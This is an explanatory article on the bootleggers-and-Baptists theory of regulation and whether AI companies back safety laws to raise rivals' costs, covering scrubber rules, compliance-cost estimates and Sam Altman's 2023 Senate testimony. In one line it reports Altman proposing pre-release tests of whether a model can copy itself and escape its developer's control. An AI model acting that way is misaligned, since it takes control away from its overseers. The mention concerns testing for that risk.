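# Bootleggers and Baptists coalitions in AI safety legislation

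## What is the bootleggers and Baptists theory?

"Bootleggers and Baptists" is a theory of why some regulations pass and then last. The American economist Bruce Yandle named it after the supporters of state laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptist churches campaigned for these laws because they believed drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws because they had no legal competitors on Sundays. Yandle claims that much modern regulation is likewise supported by both *Baptists*, groups that favor a rule on moral or public-interest grounds, and *bootleggers*, groups that favor the same rule because they profit from it. Baptists in this sense need not be religious, and bootleggers have usually broken no law. Critics of AI safety legislation now use the theory to question why AI companies support such laws, and Yandle has applied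 it to AI regulation in the magazine *Reason*.

Yandle grew up in Georgia, where people commonly talked about bootleggers who backed the churches' campaigns, as his former colleague Richard McKenzie recalls in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020). His theory came out of his work in Washington at the president's Council on Wage and Price Stability, which he joined in 1976. There he reviewed rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies. Like many academic economists, he arrived believing that costly rules were mistakes and that regulators needed lessons in supply and demand. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a plant-wide target would have achieved the same reduction for much less money.

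The job was not what Yandle expected. He wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of the regulators knew economics quite well and that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules. Some representatives feared that the Council would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

Yandle answered by dropping the assumption that regulators try to minimize costs to society. He reasoned that they minimize their own costs, such as those of making mistakes, enforcing rules, and annoying legislators who have industries and workers to look after. A simple rule that treats everyone alike keeps the risk of mistakes and the work of enforcement low. Firms and unions want protection from competition, new technology, and losses that threaten profits and jobs. A carefully drafted regulation can give them that protection while the public believes its only purpose is the public good.

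### The two groups and what each contributes

Yandle put the theory more sharply in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). Durable social regulation, meaning rules on matters such as health, safety and the environment, appears when two distinctly different groups both demand it. Baptists loudly supply a public reason for the rule. Bootleggers, who are less visible, spend some of the profit they expect from the rule on politics, for instance through campaign contributions. In Yandle's view, neither group's support is enough alone, because a politician needs both a reason to give voters and resources to stay in office.

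Bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than about its principle. They supported a ban on Sunday sales but would never have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, because they would have lost their customers. Many Baptists might have welcomed both. Yandle added that bootleggers can rely on Baptists to monitor enforcement. When a congregation reports a bar for opening on Sunday, it protects the bootleggers' market at no expense to them.

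The two groups need not conspire, or even meet. The economist Dwight Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, describes the alliance as often implicit and only sometimes explicit, and Boudreaux and Meiners call the combination "often odd and unintentional". A lack of contact between a company and a campaign group therefore does not rule out a coalition in Yandle's sense. Equally, if a company gains from a rule, that does not show that it helped to write the rule or that the campaigners were working for the company.

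Yandle treated regulation as the product of a political market. In his account, such rules last because their supporters have already spent money and effort to get them, and will defend them until something outside the bargain changes. The changes he listed were new technology, population shifts, unexpected changes in the price of labor or materials, and new information that reaches voters. For example, microwave and satellite transmission weakened AT&T's protected telephone monopoly by opening more profitable fields than the regulated one. Without such a change, Yandle thought the easiest reform was to cut paperwork, since that saves money for regulators and regulated firms and leaves the underlying bargain alone.

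### Earlier theories of regulation

The oldest account of regulation is the public-interest theory, which holds that governments regulate to protect the public, typically where a market has failed. On this view, a harmful rule is either a mistake or a means to some other social goal. The theory lost ground when economists began to measure what regulation did. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, traces the change to work that George Stigler and Claire Friedland began in 1962, which found little sign that regulation held down electricity rates. After that, Peltzman writes, the theory survived mainly as a guide to what regulators ought to do.

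The capture theory then took its place for about a decade. *Regulatory capture* means steering a law or regulator towards the interests of the regulated industry or part of it. According to the theory, compact groups, usually producers, dominate regulatory decisions because consumers are too scattered to resist. Yandle criticized the theory for giving no way to tell which of the many interest groups trying to capture the same regulator would succeed.

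In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry can seek four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer control of entry to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any cash subsidy. Licenses are an especially effective barrier, since practicing without one is a criminal offense. In return, the industry offers a political party votes and resources. Voters rarely object, because each loses only a little and would have to spend more than that to find out about it.

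Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusions. He tested the theory on the dates when American states began licensing 11 occupations, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. A writer in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, puts overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article. Stigler also found that politics can favor small firms. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8 percent. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers remember it as the classic statement of capture.

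Peltzman revised the theory in 1976. He argued that no single group gets everything it wants, because regulators have to balance the demands of several groups that can reward or punish them, including the general public. Regulation therefore still serves the public interest to some extent. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes his later comments, which go further. He suggests that drug testing rules and the American banking reforms of 2010 may do good on balance, even though they favor large firms, which can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

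Yandle described his theory as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman, who had explained why private interests obtain favorable rules. He wanted to explain why those interests need a public-interest argument to get those rules, and why sincere believers in that argument are so useful to them.

### The scrubber rule of the 1970s

Yandle's best illustration is a rule on coal-fired power plants. Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, which contributes to respiratory illness. In the 1970s a utility could reduce these emissions by burning low-sulfur coal, which came mostly from the western United States, or by installing a scrubber, which removes sulfur from the exhaust gases. In 1971 the EPA limited new plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU of heat. Utilities could meet this limit with low-sulfur coal alone, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981).

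Utilities from Illinois to Louisiana had begun to import cleaner western coal, which threatened producers of high-sulfur coal in the East. Environmental groups had their own reasons to favor scrubbers. Regulators could require this known technology everywhere, and in the West, where utilities already burned clean coal, it would bring emissions far below the legal limit. In a 1980 article, the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler reconstructed how the two groups then shaped the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The magazine *Regulation* summarized their article in *The Clean Air Act* (1981).

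Congress debated changes to the act in 1976 and 1977. Legislators had to settle whether to lower the ceiling of 1.2 pounds and, separately, whether to require scrubbing of all coal or let utilities choose.

| | Scrubbing required | Scrubbing optional |
|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling stays at 1.2 pounds** | Acceptable to eastern coal interests and to environmental groups | Environmental groups and eastern coal interests both opposed it |
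| **Lower ceiling** | Environmental groups liked it best; utilities and eastern coal interests opposed it | Eastern coal interests and environmental groups defeated it |

Ackerman and Hassler thought that a lower ceiling with optional scrubbing would have given cleaner air for less money, but it lost to what they called a "clean air/dirty coal coalition". The United Mine Workers lobbied together with the National Clean Air Coalition, and a Sierra Club spokesman complained that cheap western coal was making eastern high-sulfur coal hard to sell. The moral argument was serious. President Carter's energy plan would move power plants from oil to coal, and in a July 1977 statement the EPA's deputy administrator, Barbara Blum, called scrubbers the best way to protect public health from that change (EPA, 1977).

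Yandle simplified the history somewhat when he wrote that the 1977 statute required scrubbers at all new coal plants. The coalition settled for ambiguous language in the statute instead of asking Congress for an explicit mandate, and it helped fill a committee report with calls to protect eastern coal. After both houses had passed their bills, a conference committee added a requirement that new plants cut emissions by an unspecified percentage of what untreated fuel would have produced. The EPA set the percentage in a June 1979 rule, which kept the 1.2-pound ceiling and required plants to remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, or at least 70 percent if their emissions were already low. Nobody in the later court case disputed that even 70 percent required a scrubber with the technology of the time. The EPA expected utilities to spend tens of billions of dollars on pollution control by 1995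 under the new standards.

The coalition did not extend to every part of the rule. In early 1979 the EPA was apparently considering a lower ceiling. The National Coal Association objected, and Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia and President Carter joined the discussions, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (1981). The EPA left the ceiling unchanged. It conceded that a stricter one was technically feasible but said it would badly disrupt the coal market. The Environmental Defense Fund sued over this decision, and the coal association took the EPA's side in court. The Sierra Club sued because the removal requirement could fall below 90 percent, and the utilities sued because they thought 90 percent too high. The judges upheld the whole rule and did not find that Byrd had put undue pressure on the agency. A law review article, *EPA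 bends to industry pressure on coal NSPS*, presents the coal industry and environmentalists as opponents in the fight over how strict the rule should be.

The two groups were allies on scrubbing but opponents on the ceiling, within the same regulation, which fits Yandle's point about details. The bootleggers were the utilities' suppliers and the miners those suppliers employed. They gained from the rule, while the utilities, which had to buy the scrubbers, fought it.

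### Clues that a coalition is at work

Yandle drew a list of clues from this case and others. One is a technology standard, which prescribes equipment rather than a result. Others are stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones, special review procedures for newcomers, and grandfather clauses, which exempt existing businesses. All of them shelter existing producers. A performance standard, which prescribes a result, exposes those producers to competition because it rewards any competitor who finds a cheaper way to comply. An emissions tax is even less attractive to them, and Yandle doubted that any firm had ever lobbied for one.

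Such clauses can have severe effects. According to NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke found that the Clean Air Act's lenient treatment of old coal plants helped utilities keep them running decades longer than legislators had anticipated. They estimated that the pollution killed hundreds of thousands of people.

The clues are not proof. Legislators had an ordinary reason to spare old plants, since adding controls to them is expensive. A coalition can also form without any of these clauses. In the early 1990s, courts and agencies closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers in order to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose so much that its first-quarter earnings went up by 81 percent, to $86.6 million. The closures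 simply limited output, and both environmentalists and timber owners had reason to welcome them.

### Objections and replies

Almost every regulation benefits somebody and comes with a moral justification, so an observer who looks for a bootlegger and a Baptist after the event will nearly always find them. Yandle wrote in 1999 that once people know the theory, the pairs seem to be everywhere, and he meant this as a recommendation. McKenzie remembers many of Yandle's colleagues asking whether the argument was "too neat and settled". Yandle's treatment of the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement gives some grounds for this suspicion. He fitted corn growers, Shell and the European Union into the theory, and it is hard to say what any of them could have done to contradict it. Even the founding example has another possible explanation. A reader's comment at Econlib (2014) suggests that states banned selling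 alcohol but not drinking it because a sales ban was cheaper to enforce, and Yandle's own list of regulators' costs includes enforcement.

Defenders answer the charge that the theory fits everything partly from experience. Susan Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, applied the theory to her own years in government under several administrations. She found the pattern universal, but the moral arguments that win differ a great deal from one administration to the next, and regulatory institutions can strengthen or weaken the pressure. She also observed that companies that generally favor less regulation often join coalitions to resist particular deregulatory measures. This supports the theory, because someone who assumed that businesses simply dislike rules would not expect it. Her finding that the pattern is universal does less to answer the charge.

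Lee, who is sympathetic to the theory, offers a better test of it with a counterexample. In a 2014 book, Yandle and Adam Smith, a present-day economist, compared moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries to a sailboat without wind. Lee replies with laws against "price gouging" after natural disasters. These laws keep outside sellers away but also hold down local merchants' own prices, so the merchants aren't clearly bootleggers. No organized Baptists are necessary either, because politicians know that voters detest price gougers. If Lee is right, the strong version of the theory, that a rule needs both groups, is false. His example doesn't refute the weaker version, that a rule is more likely to pass and to last when both groups support it.

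The theory also explains little about why one coalition forms and not another. In the scrubber case, environmental groups could have sided with the producers of clean western coal. Ackerman and Hassler were surprised that they did not, and explained it by the history of earlier lawsuits over old plants, which no general theory would have included. Lee makes a related point about the American health care reform of 2010, where groups with moral arguments campaigned on both sides. The usual defense is that Yandle never meant to replace Stigler, whose theory predicts that small, concentrated groups with a lot at stake will prevail. That is fair, but it means relying on a theory that itself had little statistical support.

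A different objection is that even when the theory is correct and a company supports a rule because it profits, the rule may still be good. Motive (why a group supports a rule), effect (who gains and loses from it), and merit (whether it makes the public better off) are separate questions, and evidence about motive doesn't settle the other two.

The scrubber rule was at least defensible as environmental policy, even though eastern coal interests had helped to shape it. Lowell Smith of the EPA and Russell Randle, a former member of its staff, replied to Ackerman and Hassler in a private capacity in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981). They argued that Ackerman and Hassler had attacked the stricter 1978 proposal and paid little attention to the rule that the EPA adopted. The agency projected that in 1995 sulfur dioxide emissions would be 14 percent lower nationally under the final rule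 than under the 1971 standard, and lower in every region. The rule's capital cost to the year 2000 would be $48 billion, $34 billion less than that of the 1978 proposal. The alternative of a lower emissions ceiling came out about equal on cost and emissions, within the model's margin of error. These projections assumed a newer and cheaper kind of scrubber. With the costs of the older kind, emissions in the Midwest would have risen slightly.

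Defenders of the theory can accept all of this and keep most of their position. A worthwhile rule may still contain clauses that serve only its bootleggers, so an unexpected supporter is a good reason to read its clauses closely. But the supporter's profit is not an argument against the rule as a whole.

### Terms used in AI legislation

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators who want to regulate only these companies usually write a *coverage threshold* into the law, an amount of training computation, revenue or spending above which the law applies. They measure computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Yandle was interested in this kind of detail because it determines which competitors bear the cost of a rule.

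An *open-weight model* is a model that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer cannot recall the model or supervise what others do with it, so a duty to monitor or shut down a model is much harder for that developer to meet than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

*Licensing* forbids an activity without prior government permission, which the government can withdraw. It is stricter than a duty to publish information or report accidents, and Stigler associated it more closely with barriers to entry than any other form of regulation. *Preemption* occurs when federal law overrides state laws. A preemptive statute might replace differing state laws with one strict standard, or remove them and put very little in their place. Yandle noted in 1999 that industries with national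 markets like uniform federal rules that keep newcomers out, and that environmentalists would also rather lobby one legislature than fifty.

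## How can a safety rule profit the firm it regulates?

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it better off if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, gave the idea its first formal model. Its subject was antitrust law, which already dealt with predatory pricing, the practice of selling cheaply until a rival gives up.

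A large firm that uses predatory pricing loses money faster than its victim because it sells more, and it may never recover the loss. If it raises the rival's costs instead, the rival reduces its output, and the large firm can immediately raise its own price or take over customers, even if the rival survives. Salop and Scheffman mention a mandatory product standard as one method, because it can shut out rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing. They also cite *Pennington*, a mining industry case about an industry-wide wage agreement. The dominant firms relied more on machinery, so higher wages hurt them less than their smaller, labor-intensive competitors.

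### When the leader gains

Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The small firms sell as much as they profitably can at the going price, and the dominant firm serves the remaining demand. If a measure raises the small firms' cost of producing each unit, they supply less, and the dominant firm can sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. It gains if the price rise exceeds the increase in its own average cost.

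How far the price rises depends on how customers and small firms respond. For a small change, the model implies:

price rise = increase in small firms' marginal cost ÷ (1 + *d* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*))

Here *s* is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities *d* and *f* are the percentages by which total demand falls and the small firms' supply grows when the price rises by 1 percent. If *s* is 60 percent, *d* is 0.5 and *f* is 1, the divisor is 2.25. A measure that adds $9 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by $4, and the dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than $4. If customers readily give up the product, *d* is large and the dominant firm gains little.

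This formula suits variable costs, such as wages, which grow with output. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on these. But a safety plan or an incident-reporting office is a fixed cost, about the same for a developer with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so a small firm that stays in business has no new reason to raise its price or sell less. The leader benefits mainly when the fixed cost drives small firms out or stops new ones from starting.

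Suppose a safety rule weakens the leading firm's rivals and the leader wins extra revenue *R* from them. The leader keeps a fraction *m* of that revenue after the cost of serving the new customers, and pays a compliance cost *C* whether or not it wins any. Its profit changes by *mR* − *C*, so it gains if *mR* exceeds *C*.

In an invented example, a safety rule costs every developer in a $20 billion market $20 million a year. Before the rule, every firm has a profit margin of 40 percent. Five small firms have annual sales of $40 million each, and two have $100 million each. Each of the five used to earn $16 million a year and would now lose $4 million, so all five close. The other two stay open on half their former profit. The closed firms' $200 million in sales goes elsewhere, and the market leader captures half of it.

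| Leader's result per year | Every developer pays | Firms under $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that leave small firms | $200 million | $0 |
| Sales the leader captures | $100 million | $0 |
| Profit on those sales at 40% | $40 million | $0 |
| Leader's compliance cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| **Net result** | **+$20 million** | **−$20 million** |

The leader breaks even if it captures $50 million. Other large developers may capture less. If four of them share the remaining $100 million equally, each earns an extra $10 million but pays $20 million, for a net loss of $10 million. Large companies can therefore disagree about the same rule, so the claim that "big AI companies want regulation" is too broad.

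The example leaves out any price increase on the leader's existing sales. If the leader already sells $8 billion a year, a 0.25 percent price increase would bring in another $20 million and double its net gain. Prices might not rise even that much when firms with 1 percent of the market leave, but a critic could reasonably include the effect.

### What an exemption changes

When lawmakers exempt firms with revenue under $500 million, none of the small firms in the example has to close, so the leader pays $20 million and gets nothing in return. California adopted this threshold in 2025. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York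 uses the same revenue threshold, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

An exemption creates a different problem for a firm that is about to outgrow it. A firm with $480 million in sales and a 40 percent margin earns $192 million and pays nothing under the rule. If its sales grow to $510 million, it earns $204 million before compliance costs but only $184 million after them. It needs $530 million in sales to get back to $192 million. A firm with exactly $500 million in sales, which is still exempt, needs $550 million to match its current profit.

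Such a firm has a reason to postpone a product or lobby for a higher threshold. Splitting in two wouldn't help it under a test like California's, which counts affiliates' revenue. For most successful AI companies, the problem would be brief. A firm that doubles its sales every year grows from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, and a test based on the previous year's revenue gives it more time. A slowly growing firm could stay near the threshold for years, and the leader would then face less competition from it. That benefit is much smaller and less certain than the $100 million in sales that the leader captured without the exemption.

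### What compliance actually costs

The $20 million in the example is far above the published estimates for American frontier laws. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, had leading language models read New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, and estimate the work it would require from a frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, who opposed the bill, described the first-year burden as effectively one full-time employee.

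He gave his estimate in hours. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, an earlier American Enterprise Institute study, reports the wages that California's economists used to estimate the cost of a set of privacy rules. The highest was $100.61 an hour, for lawyers. If lawyers at that wage did all the work for the RAISE Act, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. Outside lawyers charge considerably more. At an assumed $1,000 an hour, the range would be $1.1 million to $2.8 million.

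Training a frontier model costs far more than that. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts training programs for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars and reports projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. For a $300 million program, $283,000 is less than 0.1 percent of the cost, and $2.8 million is just under 1 percent. The proportion has fallen quickly as training has become more expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the training costs of three successive OpenAI models at $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. $283,000 would have been more than five times the cost of training GPT-2, about 13 percent of GPT-3's cost and 0.7 percent of GPT-4's.

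These figures need some caution because Rinehart's estimates came from language models, not companies' accounts, and he stressed how much the models disagreed. New York has since changed the act to bring it closer to California's law. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Morrison Foerster advises companies to check whether their existing documents already meet the act's requirements, so New York's law may add little for a company that already complies with California's. New York also charges large developers a fee to help cover the regulator's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

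Some higher estimates concern different laws or products. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates for AI systems in general that the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of a system's total expense, and that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. €400,000 could be serious for a small company with a hiring tool but trivial for a frontier developer. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on general-purpose models, compared the cost of the European Parliament's proposed duties with what a developer spends on chips, other hardware and engineers, and concluded that the cost would not hinder innovation in cutting-edge models.

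Audits would add to the cost. *Required Evaluations*, part of a report by the US agency NTIA, cites comments from the Chamber of Commerce, which put audit costs at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", and from another group, which called them modest compared with the cost of development.

In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the RAISE Act, argued that its June 2025 text would reach only a handful of large developers and cost them a tiny fraction of their spending, and that most of them already did nearly everything it required. His argument assumes that developers never have to hold back a model. But the text forbade releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that had to withhold a major model for that reason could lose many times more in sales than it spent on paperwork.

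If the published estimates are roughly right, they weaken the argument that companies support disclosure laws to raise rivals' costs. At a 40 percent margin, a leader that pays $283,000 would need about $700,000 in new sales to recover the money. It may gain none, because a competitor that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training will not leave the market over $283,000. A *moat*, a lasting barrier that protects a company from competitors, requires a more drastic rule.

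### Licenses and delays

Licensing benefits incumbents if they can get licenses more easily than newcomers, perhaps because the rule exempts existing models or because incumbents have larger legal departments. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examines licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing, and warns that some of these proposals could strengthen powerful incumbents even while serving a legitimate purpose. It also finds that it is hard to define licensing standards that would work across the many applications of AI. An agency without clear standards has to rely on its own judgment, and experienced applicants are likely to be better at persuading it.

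Licensing is risky for the incumbent because an agency that can refuse a newcomer can also refuse the incumbent's next model. A license also does little against established competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a market in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind. It argues that this competition threatens the leading firms' profits and so gives them a motive to seek protection from the state. That may be true, but many of those competitors could also afford a license.

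Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly against writing special laws for new technologies. Citing Stigler, he expects large technology companies to shape such laws in their own favor, and he would leave AI mostly to the general law of negligence, contract and fraud. But large companies have an advantage under general law too, because they can afford to defend a lawsuit that would bankrupt a start-up.

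Delay can protect an incumbent even if the agency eventually approves every application. A start-up with one product has to pay its engineers while it waits and has nothing to sell, but an established developer can keep selling its current model. The incumbent's next model also has to wait, however. Any given level of AI capability soon becomes cheap, as *Sovereign by necessity* observes, so a model that spends six months in a queue is worth less when it reaches the market. The company that was about to overtake the others loses the most. Since the lead changes hands, a company that would profit from a queue this year could lose the most from one next year.

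### Standards and open-weight models

A company can gain from a standard that matches what it already does, as in Salop and Scheffman's example. It spends almost nothing to comply, while its competitors have to change their methods. This works only if the company's practice is unusual and expensive to copy, and if lawmakers require the practice itself rather than the result it achieves.

Recent AI rules seem to require safety practices that most large developers already follow, which gives none of them much advantage over the others. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared the safety measures in a draft European code with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. It collected passages relevant to each measure but didn't judge whether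 any company complied. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed and that more modest ones, which mirror industry practice, had become law. Such rules do burden a developer that has neglected safety, but making that developer spend more may be the purpose of the law.

Limits on open-weight models could be worth much more to a company that sells access to its own model. A capable free model is an unusually cheap substitute, and Stigler expected industries to seek measures against substitutes. Guha and colleagues list bans or restrictions on open models above a certain capability among the proposals that followed reports about AI and biological weapons. The seller gains only if people who lose access to the free model would pay for its service, and many would not. The restriction must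 also cut off access to the free models that compete with the seller's, but copies that people have already downloaded will remain in use, and a national law has limited power over foreign developers. Some companies both sell closed models and release open ones, so their losses from a restriction could offset their gains.

### Public trust and weak rules

Besides profiting at a rival's expense, the leader can profit if official approval persuades hesitant customers to buy. A hospital or bank might use an AI system only if a regulator or independent auditor had examined it. The Decoder reports that Miles Brundage, who leads the AI auditing institute AVERI, expects insurers to play a large part in this. They could demand an independent evaluation before insuring a business that relies heavily on AI.

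Safety approval can raise sales only if some customers stay away because of safety concerns and the examination is strict enough to reassure them. If every developer passes, the whole industry sells more but no company gains an advantage over the others. One serious accident with an approved model could destroy the value of the approval for everyone. Insurers might also demand evaluations without any law, which could give companies the same benefit without a regulator.

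Trust is also the clearest case where a rule can benefit both the company and the public. Salop and Scheffman noted that when a measure increases demand, consumers may be better off even at a higher price. For AI, this depends on whether approval reliably indicates safety. A meaningless certificate could raise sales just as much for a while, but customers would be buying a product less safe than they believed.

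A company may also support a weak rule because it fears a strict one. R Street Institute gives this as one reason AI companies help write regulation, since they expect more expensive rules if they stay out. In another invented example, a strict law would cost a company $200 million a year and has a 30 percent chance of passing, so the expected cost is $60 million. A weak law would cost $20 million and reduce the chance of the strict one to 5 percent, which brings the expected cost to $29 million (95 percent of $20 million plus 5 percent of $200 million). Supporting the weak law therefore lowers the company's expected cost by $31 million, even if the law doesn't hurt any competitor.

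The calculation fails if the strict law was never likely, or if the weak law makes it more likely. Accident reports can give legislators evidence for stricter rules, and California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates every year. A company can protect itself against this by seeking federal preemption of state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026 that would write the main state laws into federal law and then stop the states from regulating on their own. Whether that would prevent stricter rules depends on how willing Congress is to strengthen the federal law later.

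Critics sometimes accuse the same company of building a moat and of seeking a weak rule. Both accusations can be true of a long bill, but they are hard to reconcile in a single clause. A moat has to be expensive for somebody, while a company trying to forestall strict regulation wants a rule that costs it as little as possible. A critic should therefore be able to name the clause and say who would pay for it.

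### Paying the campaigners

A company that expects to profit from a rule may also profit from helping the people who campaign for it. Shogren (1990) modeled this mathematically in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*. The model assumes that the regulation is controversial, so supporting it is politically damaging. Bootleggers reduce that damage by subsidizing the Baptists' lobbying. Shogren found that bootleggers do best by paying some subsidy unless a certain set of conditions holds.

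A company that would profit from a safety rule may gain by funding campaigners who support it, depending on how much the money improves the rule's chance of passing. Suppose the rule is worth $20 million to the company, and a $1 million donation would raise its chance of passing from 40 to 50 percent. The donation is worth $2 million to the company, twice its cost. If the campaigners already have plenty of money, the same donation might raise the chance only to 42 percent, and the company would lose $600,000 on average. It would lose more if journalists discovered the payment and the campaigners' reputation suffered. If several companies expect to profit from the rule, each would rather let another pay for the campaign.

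Shogren also concluded that subsidies create a moral "smoke screen" that makes it extremely difficult for observers to tell how much of the lobbying is for profit and how much is for the public interest. Economists may therefore have underestimated the amount of profit-seeking. This is a problem for a rule's critics as well as its defenders, because if nobody can separate the two kinds of lobbying, a popular moral campaign is not evidence that companies are behind it.

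In *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019) tested Yandle's point that private interests need a public-interest argument. Firms that openly use politics for private gain risk a public backlash. Amazon, for example, canceled a second headquarters in New York City after local anger over $3 billion in subsidies. McLaughlin and colleagues therefore predicted that political spending would have more influence on social regulation, where moral arguments are easier to find, than on economic regulation such as price controls. They matched industries' campaign contributions and lobbying from 1998 to 2012 with the number of federal rules aimed at each industry, and the data supported the prediction. But the number of rules doesn't show whether an industry profited from them.

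The alcohol trade provides more direct evidence of subsidies. *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* used mandatory disclosure reports to study county elections in Arkansas on whether to legalize alcohol sales. Liquor stores in neighboring counties, where sales were already legal, formed coalitions with churches to oppose legalization. The stores provided most of the money. Some religious organizations also gave money, but the churches contributed mainly in other ways.

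Campaigners don't always benefit from such an alliance. Mercatus Center's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Televangelists* examines the settlement between American states and the large tobacco companies, in which state attorneys general and private lawyers acted as brokers. They built moral support for the lawsuits, then divided the gains with the large companies at the expense of consumers, small and new tobacco companies, and anti-smoking campaigners.

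## What did AI company leaders ask for in 2023, and why were they accused of building moats?

In 2023 the heads of several AI companies asked the US government to regulate their industry. The request that drew the most attention came on May 16, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, less than six months after his company released ChatGPT. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has founded AI companies and often criticizes the technology, testified with him. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night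 and day compared to other CEOs", as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports.

Within weeks, critics said that Altman wanted a moat. Whether his proposals would have given OpenAI one depends on their details, which he explained more fully in his answers to senators than in his opening statement.

### What Altman proposed

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman gave three:

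- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away.
- A set of safety standards would include specific tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control.
- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

Altman's (2023) written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, was milder. In it he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Registration can mean little more than telling the government that a model exists. He also wanted a broad range of experts and organizations to help write and update the standards, and governments to coordinate licensing internationally. He went further in the hearing, where Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI models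 to nuclear power plants and asked whether an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its license. Altman agreed that it should.

Altman wanted licenses only for future AI systems. When Senator Mazie Hirono said that labeling AI-generated images hardly required a licensing scheme, he replied that the scheme was meant for much more powerful systems, on the way to artificial general intelligence. In written answers the following month, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) pointed out that many existing laws already applied to OpenAI's products. If Congress had followed his advice exactly, a competitor could have sold a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, without a license.

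When Kennedy also asked about money, Altman said that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. This is some evidence about his personal motive but very little about the company's. He explained in his written statement that OpenAI's investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap, and that Microsoft had made a multibillion-dollar investment that January.

### Small companies and open source

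Altman raised the danger to small competitors himself. Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, and Altman named two risks. America might slow down while China or another country moved ahead, and the rules might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". The pressure, he said, should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. He had already told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not stop start-ups, independent researchers or open-source models. (In this debate "open source" usually meant open-weight models.)

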